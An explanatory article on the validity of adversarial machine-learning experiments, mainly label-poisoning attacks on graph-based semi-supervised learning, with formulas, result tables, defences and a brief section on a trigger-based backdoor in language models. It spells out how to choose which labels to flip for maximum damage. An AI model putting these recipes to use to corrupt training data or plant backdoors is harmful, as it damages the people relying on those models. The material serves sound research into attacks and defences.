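# Threats to validity in adversarial machine-learning experiments: dataset choice, two-class tasks and random labelled splits

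## Poisoning experiments and the four kinds of validity

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail and how builders can prevent it. Much of the evidence in the field comes from experiments in which researchers act as the attacker by corrupting part of a public dataset, then train a model on it and count the extra mistakes. The count depends on the attack, but also on which dataset the researchers chose, how many of its classes they kept, which examples they labelled and how often they repeated the run. A threat to validity is a specific reason why a conclusion from such an experiment may be wrong.

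### Attacks on training data

A classifier is a model that learns from training examples how to sort new inputs, such as images or documents, into classes. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data so that the trained model makes errors. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) consider poisoning harder than evasion, because the attacker has to predict how a change in the data will affect the result of training that has not yet run.

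Attackers can poison a training set by adding false examples or by changing the features (the numbers that describe an example, such as pixel values) or labels (the class it supposedly belongs to) of existing ones. Label poisoning changes only the labels of some training examples. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, prefer it partly because it requires fewer assumptions about the attacker, who in their account needs no knowledge of the features. However, their own attack uses the features to compute how similar the inputs are to one another. Label poisoning therefore only removes the attacker's need to change the features, which is a smaller gain in realism than it first appears.

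A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes a model err on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker might add a small white square to the corner of some training images and relabel those images as "ship". If the attack works, the model classifies ordinary images correctly but labels any image with the square as a ship. This would barely change the overall error rate, so backdoor researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output. Label poisoning usually aims to damage the model's performance in general, so an error rate is the natural measure.

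### What an attack experiment consists of

Every attack experiment needs a dataset, a learning method and a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Franci and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, on any inputs. The attacker sees the inputs and the known labels but does not know which algorithm the victim will run, and can change only a fixed number of labels. Liu and colleagues consider both an attacker who knows the correct answers that the victim is trying to infer and one who has to estimate them. An attack that succeeds only when the attacker knows the correct answers is weaker evidence of a practical danger.

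An attacker's budget is the limit on what the attacker may change, and it is hard to interpret without the total it is drawn from. Liu and colleagues report that flipping two labels raised the error on a two-class handwritten-digit task to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Those two labels were 4% of the 50 labels the model had, but 0.004% of the 50,000 training examples.

The last two parts are a measure of harm and a comparison. The simplest comparison is with the same model trained without poisoning, whose error is called the clean error. The error increase is the error after poisoning minus the clean error, in percentage points. Researchers who claim that a new attack improves on older ones also need a baseline attack, which is an earlier attack run against the same model with the same budget.

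### Semi-supervised learning and the labelled split

Labels are often expensive because people have to supply them by hand, while unlabelled data are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and assumes that similar inputs tend to belong to the same class. It is an attractive target for label poisoning because the model uses each known label to classify many other examples.

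Researchers usually test such methods on fully labelled datasets, revealing some of the labels to the learning method and withholding the rest for evaluation. This division is called the labelled split. Franci and colleagues revealed the labels of 5%, 15% or 25% of the examples, chosen at random.

The split allows two ways of counting errors. Transductive error is the share of unlabelled training examples that receive a wrong label. Inductive error is the error on new test data of a model trained on both the given and the inferred labels. The distinction goes back to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. In *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle (2006) credits him with the idea of predicting only for a known set of points instead of learning a rule for all possible inputs. Chapelle adds that graph-based methods are naturally transductive, because a graph contains only the points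 used to build it.

Label propagation is such a method. It spreads known labels to similar examples over a weighted graph whose nodes are the examples. The weight between examples i and j is typically w_ij = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), which is close to 1 for near-identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty proposed holding the known labels fixed and choosing the remaining values to minimise the sum of w_ij(y_i − y_j)² over all pairs, which penalises differences between strongly connected examples. At the minimum, each unlabelled example's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

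Let L stand for the labelled examples and U for the unlabelled ones, let W be the matrix of weights, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of W. The averaging condition then reads D_UU y_U = W_UU y_U + W_UL y_L, and solving it for the unknown values gives

y_U = (D_UU − W_UU)^-1 W_UL y_L

With two classes, coded +1 and −1, the sign of each value is the inferred label.

Four points in a row are enough to show the method at work. The first has the label +1 and the last has the label −1. The two between them have no label, though the first of them truly belongs to the positive class and the second to the negative. Each point connects to its neighbours with weight 1. Each unlabelled point has two neighbours, so D_UU has 2 on its diagonal, and W_UU has a 1 linking the two unlabelled points. The inverse of D_UU − W_UU is the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).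 Each unlabelled point touches exactly one labelled point, so W_UL is the identity matrix, and the inferred values are

2/3 × (+1) + 1/3 × (−1) = +1/3 and 1/3 × (+1) + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3.

Both signs are correct and the transductive error is zero.

There are two ways to check this result. Bengio (2006) describes an iterative version, in which the unlabelled points start at 0 and labels spread to neighbours until the values stop changing. In the chain, with the known labels held fixed, the first unlabelled point takes the values 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, converging to 1/3. Zhu and colleagues interpret the result using random walks. A particle that starts at the first unlabelled point and steps left or right at random reaches the positive end first with probability 2/3 and the negative end first with probability 1/3. The difference between these probabilities is also 1/3.

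Now the attacker flips the +1 label. Both labelled points are then −1, so any average of them is −1 and both unlabelled points become −1. One of those two is wrong, so a single flip has raised the transductive error from 0% to 50%. The error spreads because label propagation never changes a known label. Zhu and colleagues stated that they assumed the given labels were free of noise. Where that is doubtful, they suggested attaching the label to an extra node beside the example, so that the example's value can change.

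The same chain shows why the labelled split matters. Suppose the split had revealed the labels of the first two points, both positive. Label propagation would then give +1 to the other two, which are both negative, and the clean error would be 100%. An attack that flipped the label of the second point would turn both inferred labels to −1 and reduce the error to zero. Such results are rarer in real datasets, which are far larger, but Zhu and colleagues still redrew their labelled examples whenever a class was missing.

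### Where the four kinds of validity come from

The vocabulary for such problems comes from the social sciences. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced internal and external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley applied them to research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Cook and Campbell expanded the two kinds of validity to four in 1979. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002), Shadish, Cook and Campbell revised the definitions into the form now in common use.

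Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so it is a property of inferences, never of designs. The same poisoning experiment can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The two-label flip that Liu and colleagues describe is strong evidence that a particular model with 50 labels is fragile, but much weaker evidence that semi-supervised learning is unsafe.

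Software-engineering researchers later took up the scheme, and many of their papers have a "Threats to Validity" section. Franci and colleagues, who published at a software-engineering conference, include one that covers internal, external and construct validity but omits statistical conclusion validity. They list the random choice of labelled examples as a threat to external validity. Under internal validity they mainly discuss whether their code is correct, which is narrower than what Campbell meant by the term. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on the headings in such a section and has to ask how each threat affects the conclusion.

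Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons of programs that detect network intrusions, each of which ranked a different method first: random forests, deep feed-forward networks and recurrent networks. Le argues that the results disagree because the researchers ran their evaluations differently, in ways known to shift accuracy by more than the gaps between the methods. This explanation is plausible, but it is a judgement from a narrative review that did not test it by rerunning the three studies under common conditions.

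Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, adapts the four kinds of validity to models that predict labels, but concedes that a rival approach from educational testing is more thorough. Under that approach, which Anglin traces to Michael Kane and Samuel Messick, researchers write out every assumption between a score and its interpretation and then challenge the weakest. A researcher who uses the four kinds of validity as a checklist examines only the threats on the list. Anglin keeps the checklist because a full argument is hard to construct and because the rival approach is less useful for questions of cause. The second reason matters more for poisoning experiments because the claim that an attack did the damage is a claim about cause.

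### The four kinds in a poisoning experiment

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome really vary together, and how strongly. In an attack experiment, the treatment is the poisoning and the outcome is the error. Suppose one attack beats another by one percentage point, averaged over three random splits, while the error of each attack varies by several points from split to split. Their order could reverse with three new splits. Franci and colleagues repeated their effectiveness experiments between three and ten times, depending on how much computing they required, and reported averages. They checked by hand for large variations and acknowledged that further runs might still produce outliers. Readers who are given only an average cannot estimate the spread.

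Internal validity concerns whether the attack, rather than some other part of the setup, caused the measured effect. Campbell and Stanley saw almost no scientific value in a study that observes one group once, after the treatment, without a comparison. An experiment that reports the error after poisoning but not the clean error has this design. On a task of telling cats from ships in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Franci and colleagues found a transductive error of 33.62% after their attack had flipped 5% of the known labels. The clean error was already 19.12% because the task is difficult with only one example in twenty labelled, so the attack added 14.5 points. A subtler problem arises if researchers draw different labelled splits for the clean and poisoned models, because the difference in error then combines the effect of the attack with that of the draw.

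Construct validity concerns whether a measurement captures what the researchers claim it does. It can fail even when the number is accurate and the attack caused it. For example, whether an attack "breaks the classifier" can depend on which error is measured. On handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, with a quarter of the examples labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, Franci and colleagues measured a transductive error (the error rate of the inferred labels) of 17.47%. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the resulting labels, and it misclassified only 1.62% of new images. Without poisoning, the two errors were 0.58% and 0.42% respectively. If the victim wants the inferred labels, for instance to fill in a database, the transductive error is the right measure. If the victim wants a working classifier,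 the attack did little at this budget, and the transductive error would overstate the harm about tenfold.

External validity concerns whether a result holds for other data, models and settings. Franci and colleagues compared their attack with older ones, including a greedy attack that at each step flips the label whose change does the most immediate damage. When 5% of the examples were labelled and the attacker could flip 20% of those labels, label propagation had a transductive error of 3.04% on two MNIST digits under the greedy attack, against 43.98% under Franci and colleagues' attack. On RCV1, a collection of news stories, the errors were 38.77% and 42.37%. A paper that tested only the digits would have made the greedy attack look nearly harmless. All of these tasks have two classes, although MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain ten and RCV1 contains 103, so the results don't establish how either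 attack performs on the full problems.

Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. Shadish and colleagues make this point about randomised experiments, which help answer questions of cause but frequently hamper generalisation. In poisoning experiments, the trade-off comes from limited computing time. Franci and colleagues needed about 15 days on a rented machine to run all their experiments once. Each additional dataset would have strengthened the case for external validity but left less time to repeat the runs.

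## The main example: flipping labels in graph-based semi-supervised learning

Two linked studies show how researchers build and test label-poisoning attacks. In 2019, Liu and colleagues treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem, in what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning against graph-based semi-supervised learning. In 2022, Franci and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a simple ranking of the labelled points and compared their attack with the earlier ones. Both studies focus on label propagation and use only two classes for classification.

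### Flipping labels as an optimisation problem

Liu and colleagues write the label-propagation formula as y_U = K y_L, where K = (D_UU − W_UU)^-1 W_UL. Each row of K gives the labelled points' shares in one unlabelled point's value, and these shares add up to 1. In the chain of four points, for example, the row for the first unlabelled point is (2/3, 1/3). K depends only on the features, so an attacker can compute it once and find the effect of any set of label flips by multiplication.

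Let δ be a list with one entry for each labelled point, which is −1 if the attacker flips that point's label and +1 otherwise. Let y*_U be the true labels of the unlabelled points, and let c be the largest number of labels the attacker may flip. The attacker chooses δ to

minimise −½ ‖sign(K(y_L ⊙ δ)) − y*_U‖², with at most c entries of δ equal to −1,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A correct inferred label adds nothing to the squared distance, while a wrong one adds 2² = 4. The whole expression therefore equals −2 times the number of errors, and minimising it maximises the transductive error. An attacker who doesn't know the true labels can substitute the labels that the clean model infers. The attack then maximises the number of inferred labels that change, whether or not they were right to begin with.

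With 50 labels and at most two flips, the attacker could try all 1,275 combinations. With 1,000 labels and 30 flips, there are more than 10^57. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer, and they offer two approximate solvers.

The greedy solver repeatedly makes the flip that improves the objective most until it has used up the budget. Its weakness is that it considers only one flip at a time. Suppose three labelled points, all positive, have shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in an unlabelled point's value. Flipping the first reduces the value from 1 to 0.2, which is still positive, and flipping either of the others reduces it less. Flipping any two makes the value negative. No single flip improves the objective, so the greedy solver may never reach the second.

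The probabilistic solver gives each labelled point j a probability α_j of being flipped and improves all the probabilities together. It minimises

−½ E‖sign(K(y_L ⊙ z)) − y*_U‖² + (λ/2)‖α‖²,

where each z_j is −1 with probability α_j and +1 otherwise, E is the average over these random draws, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the probabilities small. In the example with three labelled points, raising one probability now increases the expected number of errors as long as the other labels have some chance of flipping too. The sign function and the random flips both jump between two values, which rules out gradient-based optimisation. Liu and colleagues therefore replace them with smooth approximations and then follow the gradient. At the end, the attacker flips the c labels with the highest probabilities.

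Liu and colleagues also attack regression, where labels are numbers and the attacker can shift each one slightly. This problem is continuous, and they prove that a gradient method reaches the best solution under mild conditions.

### How many flips it took

For classification, Liu and colleagues used images of the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and a two-class version of RCV1. They compared their attack with random flips and with two simple rules for finding important points. The first rule flips the labels of the points with the highest degree, which is the total weight of a point's connections. The second uses PageRank, which also takes into account how important a point's neighbours are. They drew the labelled points at random and varied how many there were, but do not state how many draws they used for each result.

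In the main experiment, the attacker knew the true labels and the victim's value of γ in the similarity formula. Using the greedy solver, the attacker reduced accuracy on the digits from 98.46% to 50% by flipping three labels. The abstract reports two flips among 50,000 training examples, but the paper's list of datasets gives 26,014 examples for this task, so the exact budget is uncertain, though tiny on any of these figures. The random, degree and PageRank baselines did little damage.

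Extra labels made the model harder to poison, because each unlabelled point could draw on more labelled ones. With 1,000 labels, raising the error to around 50% took about five flips (0.5% of the labels) on the digits and about 30 (3%) on RCV1.

Liu and colleagues then removed some of the attacker's advantages. When the attacker had to estimate the true labels, the solver flipped the same labels as when it knew them, on both datasets, except when it could flip only one label on RCV1. This surprised them, and a likely reason is that the clean model was right on more than 98% of the digits, so the estimates were nearly identical to the true labels. The result may not carry over to tasks on which the clean model makes many mistakes. On a regression task, they also gave the attacker the wrong γ. Guessing one-eighth of the true value reduced the victim's error only from 0.223 to 0.218. Guessing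 much too high weakened the attack more, because the points in the attacker's graph were then nearly isolated.

In a separate comparison on RCV1, with 1,000 labels and up to 29 flips, the probabilistic solver did more damage than the greedy one at larger budgets. This is what we would expect from the example with three labelled points, because larger budgets allow more combinations of flips that the greedy solver misses.

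### Ranking labels by their influence

Franci and colleagues avoid optimisation altogether. Their attack uses the similarities between points and needs neither the true labels of the unlabelled points nor estimates of them. It works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled point i and every other point j, divide the weight w_ij by the total weight attached to j. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1 for each i. The result, e_ij, is the direct influence of j on i.
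2. For each unlabelled point, add up the direct influence it receives from labelled points. A labelled point that supplies more than half of this total is the unlabelled point's major influencer.
3. For each labelled point, count the unlabelled points of which it is the major influencer. This count is its major influence range:

MIR(j) = the number of unlabelled points i for which e_ij / Σ_m e_im > 0.5, where m runs over the labelled points.

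4. Flip the labels of the k labelled points with the highest major influence range, where k is the budget.

The threshold is one half because, with two classes, a label with more than half of the influence outweighs all the others combined. In the chain of four points, each unlabelled point is connected to one labelled point, which supplies all of its direct labelled influence. Both labelled points therefore have a major influence range of 1, and flipping the positive one did produce exactly one error.

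The method is fast because it ignores indirect influence and scores each label separately. Direct influence leaves out labels that reach a point through other unlabelled points, which K includes. In the chain, the nearer label's direct share is 100%, while its share under K is two-thirds. The nearer label ranks first under both measures, but in a denser graph they could give different rankings. Because the method scores each label separately, it can also miss flips that work only in combination, as the greedy solver can. For example, an unlabelled point with shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has no major influencer, although two flips would change its inferred label.

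The ranking also doesn't depend on whether the inferred labels are correct. Suppose a labelled cat is the major influencer of an unlabelled ship, and the clean model wrongly infers "cat" for the ship. Flipping the cat's label corrects this mistake, but the major influence range still counts the ship as damage. The range estimates how many inferred labels would change, which is close to the number of new errors only if the clean model is mostly right.

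### Testing whether influence predicts harm

Franci and colleagues used three two-class tasks: 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and ships, and 20,242 news texts from RCV1. The separate test sets contained 2,163 images, 2,000 images and 677,399 texts. The number of known labels ranged from 500 (5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs) to 5,060 (25% of the RCV1 texts). Franci and colleagues started at 5% because it was the smallest share at which the clean models were more than 80% accurate on all three tasks.

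Their first experiment tested whether major influence range ranks points in the same order as the error caused by flipping their labels. They flipped the label of one labelled point, ran the semi-supervised algorithm, recorded the transductive error, restored the label and moved on to the next point. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between major influence range and error. This is the share of pairs of points that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The reported correlations are averages over three to ten random labelled splits.

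Under label propagation, the correlation was 0.95 to 0.96 on MNIST, 0.41 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 to 0.56 on RCV1. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.95 means the ranking puts about 97% of pairs in the right order, and 0.42 means about 71%. The ranking is therefore nearly perfect on MNIST but only moderately informative on CIFAR-10. The share of labelled points made little difference.

They repeated the experiment with label spreading, a related algorithm that normalises the graph differently and lets known labels shift a little towards those of their neighbours. The correlations fell to about 0.6 on MNIST, 0.3 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on RCV1. Some decline is unsurprising, because the ranking comes from the formula for label propagation.

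Franci and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the distance between classes, which they say is smaller in MNIST than in CIFAR-10. Another possible explanation is that the ranking assumes the clean model is right. With 5% to 25% of points labelled, the clean transductive error was about 1% on MNIST, 7% to 12% on RCV1 and 17% to 19% on CIFAR-10, and the correlations were higher where this error was lower. The study tested neither explanation, and three datasets are too few to tell them apart.

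### Error after poisoning

In the next experiments, Franci and colleagues flipped 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the known labels at once, inferred the remaining labels, and trained two classifiers on the full set. These were a random forest of 100 trees and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They chose these models to test whether the damage carries over to classifiers that learn very differently from graph-based methods. They ran each setting five times and reported the average.

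The comparison with the greedy and probabilistic attacks used Liu and colleagues' own code. It covered only label propagation, on which all three attacks are based. The table gives the error rates, in percent, with 15% of the training points labelled.

| Task | Clean | Influence, 5% flipped | Greedy, 5% | Probabilistic, 5% | Influence, 20% flipped | Greedy, 20% | Probabilistic, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
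| **Transductive error** | | | | | | | |
| MNIST | 0.69 | 16.09 | 1.27 | 5.67 | 45.71 | 1.27 | 20.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.52 | 32.03 | 26.62 | 18.70 | 51.66 | 26.62 | 28.90 |
| RCV1 | 8.19 | 22.00 | 18.13 | 18.69 | 46.26 | 39.10 | 39.96 |
| **Inductive error, random forest** | | | | | | | |
| MNIST | 0.56 | 2.27 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 34.17 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.25 | 22.10 | 24.06 | 18.55 | 53.45 | 24.04 | 23.75 |
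| RCV1 | 5.85 | 9.77 | 10.85 | 13.28 | 44.08 | 23.38 | 53.40 |

The influence attack produced the highest transductive error on every task, at every budget and with every share of labelled points. Its lead was wide on the two image tasks, where a larger budget did not help the greedy attack, and narrower on RCV1. Franci and colleagues report that their attack increased error by 50% more on average than the earlier attacks did.

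The results for the random forest are more mixed. On RCV1, the probabilistic attack did the most damage at both budgets, and on CIFAR-10 the greedy attack was slightly ahead at 5%. A significance test pooled over all the results favoured the influence attack, but on RCV1 alone the influence and probabilistic attacks did not differ significantly.

The random forest tolerated a few flipped labels on MNIST, but its error under the influence attack rose from 2.27% with 5% of the labels flipped to 10.31% with 10% and 34.17% with 20%.

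The victim's choice of algorithm also mattered. Franci and colleagues compared label propagation with label spreading, with 25% of the points labelled. As the attacker's budget grew, the final models' error on CIFAR-10 rose about twice as steeply under label propagation as under label spreading. The pattern was similar, though less exact, on the other two tasks. A victim could therefore reduce the harm from this attack by switching to label spreading, a closely related algorithm, although the study did not test an attack designed for it.

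### Running time

Franci and colleagues measured each attack's median time to choose 20 labels over 50 runs. The influence attack took 8 seconds on MNIST, 6 on CIFAR-10 and 55 on RCV1. The probabilistic attack took 30, 18 and 110 seconds, and the greedy attack took 86, 479 and 711. The running times of the influence and probabilistic attacks don't depend on the budget, because both score every label once and then choose the highest-scoring ones. The greedy attack searches again for each flip, so at its speed on RCV1, choosing 1,000 labels would take about ten hours.

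Speed matters less to a real attacker, who needs to poison a dataset only once, than to a researcher, who has to run the attack for every dataset, budget and labelled split.

### Relabelling as a defence

A defender can compute the major influence range too, and use it to decide which labels to check by hand. Franci and colleagues tested this by running their own attack on 10% of the known labels, then letting the defender either correct the labels with the highest major influence range or label extra points. In both cases, the defender could handle one-third as many points as were attacked. The table gives the transductive errors with 25% of the points labelled, as percentages averaged over five runs.

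| Task | Clean | Poisoned, no defence | Extra labels | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.58 | 29.94 | 27.21 | 17.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.34 | 35.67 | 34.78 | 23.75 |
| RCV1 | 6.91 | 33.18 | 31.07 | 20.31 |

Relabelling removed 44% of the error increase on MNIST, 65% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on RCV1. Extra labels removed less than 10% on each task. If a team suspects that someone has tampered with its labels, checking influential labels looks like a much better use of time than collecting new ones.

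However, the test favours the defence. The major influence range depends on the features and on which points have labels, but not on the labels' values. Flipping labels therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, and the defender checks exactly the labels that the attacker flipped first. If the attacker chose labels differently, for instance with the probabilistic solver, some of the checked labels would already be correct. Franci and colleagues didn't test this, so their results are better read as an upper estimate of what relabelling can achieve.

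### Later attacks and defences

Most later work on this family of attacks concerns graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. In *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022), Liu, Huang and Yi used label propagation as a stand-in for such networks. Their attack treats the known labels as continuous numbers, computes how much a small change in each one affects the objective, and changes the labels with the largest effect. On RCV1 it reduced the accuracy of label propagation more than the greedy and probabilistic solvers did. Changing the labels it chose also damaged several graph neural networks trained on citation graphs, in which the nodes are papers. Liu, Huang and Yi did not compare their attack with Franci and colleagues' influence ranking, published the same year, so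 it is unclear which is stronger.

Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, argue that earlier studies of graph neural networks overstated the damage from flipped labels because they did not simulate a competent defender. Once the defender tuned the model's settings on Cora-ML, a citation graph, the attack by Liu, Huang and Yi did no more harm than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%. The 2019 probabilistic attack, adapted to graphs, also became weaker after tuning.

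Lingam and colleagues then built stronger attacks by replacing the count of wrong labels with the sum of the scores that a simplified linear model gives to the correct classes. If the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class each flipped label will take, each flip changes this sum by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. The attacker can then find the exact optimum by sorting the labels by that amount. Label propagation is also linear in the known labels before the sign function is applied, so the same shortcut should work there. Minimizing the sum is easier than the original problem but not equivalent to it, because a lower sum does not always mean more errors.

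Simple rules for choosing which labels to flip can also work better than the 2019 results suggested. Lingam and colleagues found that random and degree-based flips sometimes beat more elaborate attacks under their stricter evaluation. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists node degree as one way to choose the labels when the victim adds random noise to the data to protect privacy.

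Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, automate part of what Franci and colleagues left to human checkers. They train a second network to find nodes whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. They then give the most suspicious nodes the labels that hurt the classifier most, train the classifier on these, and repeat. They report higher accuracy than existing defences on several benchmark graphs. Their method looks for labels that seem wrong, whereas the major influence range finds labels that would do great harm if they were wrong. Because their method relies on a poisoned label standing out from its surroundings, an attacker who flipped several neighbouring labels together would probably be harder to detect.

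## Choosing what to measure and how to count the attacker's budget

The same attack can look severe or trivial depending on how researchers measure its harm and the attacker's effort. Each measure supports only some claims, so researchers should choose measures that support the claim they intend to make.

### Error, error increase and ratio

The error after poisoning supports a claim about how the victim's model performs, such as "a model trained on these data gets a third of its inputs wrong". Showing how much of that error the attacker caused requires the increase in error over a model trained on clean data.

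Dividing the poisoned error by the clean error gives the factor by which poisoning multiplies the mistakes users see. This ratio matters most when the clean model is nearly perfect. If a spam filter's error rises from 0.3% to 3%, its users find ten times as many misfiled emails, although the increase is only 2.7 percentage points.

A ratio of error rates is unstable when the denominator is tiny. Franci and colleagues report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers had error rates 1.22 to 30.8 times as high after their influence attack as after earlier attacks. The 30.8 matches a random forest trained on MNIST digits, with 25% of the images labelled and 15% of those labels flipped. Its error was 18.50% under the influence attack and 0.60% under the probabilistic one. On a test set of 2,163 images, 0.60% is about 13 mistakes. Four more mistakes under the probabilistic attack would have cut the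 ratio to below 24 but reduced the gap of 17.9 percentage points by only 0.2. The reported range also leaves out settings in which the influence attack did less damage than an earlier one. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of the images labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, the neural network's error was 19.05% under the influence attack and 31.20% under the greedy one.

### Transductive and inductive error

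The transductive error overstated the harm to a newly trained classifier on the digits 1 and 7, but it can also understate that harm. With 25% of the RCV1 texts labelled and 20% of those labels flipped, the probabilistic attack produced a transductive error of 40.12%, but the random forest trained on the resulting labels misclassified 53.40% of new texts. One likely reason is that the classifier also learns from the flipped labels, which the transductive error leaves out.

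A claim based on the inductive error should also name the classifier. In the same RCV1 setting, the neural network's error was 42.64%, almost 11 points below the random forest's.

### Comparing the error increase with the share of data poisoned

An attack that raises error by three percentage points is more effective if it corrupted 1% of the data than if it corrupted 20%. Researchers who study indiscriminate attacks, which aim for errors on any input, therefore often call an attack effective if the error increase exceeds the share of data poisoned. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, apply this convention to linear classifiers, which separate two classes using a weighted sum of the features. They ran four strong attacks, each of which could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set,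 and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. The table gives their results for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Error increase (points) | Poisoned error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
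| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 11 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 12 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 167 |

Suya and colleagues list Adult as robust although its error increases by slightly more than 3 points, so they evidently treat the line as approximate. Classifying the datasets by the ratio of error after the attack to error before it would give different results. The digits 6 and 9 count as robust although their error grew tenfold, while 4 and 9 count as moderately vulnerable although theirs grew only two and a half times. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio might matter more in security-critical uses and leave the question to future work. The convention can show whether the attacker gains more than one percentage point of error for each percentage point of data, but not whether a dataset is safe to use.

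In semi-supervised learning, the result of applying the convention depends on whether the share is of the labelled data or of all the data. With 650 of the 13,007 MNIST images labelled, an attacker who flips 5% of the known labels changes about 32 of them, or 0.25% of all the images. In that setting, Franci and colleagues' influence attack raised the transductive error by 15.0 points, the probabilistic attack by 4.2 points and the greedy attack by 1.8 points. All three attacks are effective when measured against 0.25%, but only the influence attack is when measured against 5%.

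The share of known labels is the better measure of the attacker's budget here, because those labels are the only data this attacker can change, and somebody had to supply each of them. The share of all examples depends on how many unlabelled images the victim collected. A victim who doubled the collection would halve the attacker's apparent budget, although the attacker would have to flip just as many labels.

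### Errors above 50% with two classes

The highest error rate in Franci and colleagues' results is 71.76%, for a random forest trained to tell cats from ships in CIFAR-10 with 5% of the photographs labelled and 20% of those labels flipped. The error without the attack was 18.96%, so the measured increase is 52.8 points. Because there are only two classes, the victim could reverse every answer and reduce the error to 28.24%, which is 9.3 points above the error without the attack.

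In label propagation, an attacker can push the error above 50%. The inferred values are K y_L, so flipping every known label changes the sign of every inferred value. On the CIFAR-10 task, this attack would raise the transductive error from its clean value of 19.12% to 80.88%, but the inferred labels would be as informative as before, with the class names swapped. When the two classes are equally common, as they are here, the inferred labels are uninformative at an error of exactly 50%.

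If the victim can check and reverse the classifier's answers, their effective error is the smaller of the error e and 100% − e. Under the influence attack, the random forest's error in this setting was 22.36% when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, 53.32% at 10%, 68.81% at 15% and 71.76% at 20%. With reversal, these become 22.36%, 46.68%, 31.19% and 28.24%, so the victim's error peaks at 10% and falls with further flips. The greedy attack at 20% produced an error of 28.81%. The published errors for the two attacks at 20% differ by 43 points, but this victim would end up with almost the same error under either. Researchers should apply the correction to each run separately, because an average of 53% may combine runs at 30% with runs at 75%.

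The victim will reverse the model's predictions only after noticing the problem, which takes just a few trusted labels. A model that is wrong 71.76% of the time has about a 97% chance of misclassifying more than half of 20 randomly chosen examples. Without such a check, the victim would deploy the model and face the full error rate. Errors above 50% therefore support a claim about harm when the model is used unchecked, but not a claim that the attack destroyed the information in the data. In Franci and colleagues' results, 17 of the 324 error rates after poisoning are above 50%, and 12 of those come from the influence attack on CIFAR-10. Reversal doesn't work with more than two classes, because knowing that an answer is wrong no longer identifies the right one.

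### What an attack success rate needs beside it

An attack success rate supports the claim that the attacker can obtain a chosen output on demand, but on its own it doesn't show that the trigger causes that output. If the attacker wants the model to label images with a white square as "ship", the test images should exclude real ships, because a clean model would label those as ships anyway.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) study a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German, and they report two measures besides attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger for which the model does not switch language. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. A model that switched to German at random would have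 a high success rate but score low on both.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such controls. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies backdoors that exploit developers' wish for high scores. In some of its experiments, the attacker's target outputs matched the labels of a poisoned benchmark, so the backdoor itself could contribute to the reported score. A higher score after poisoning is then no evidence that the attack failed.

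### Counts and percentages

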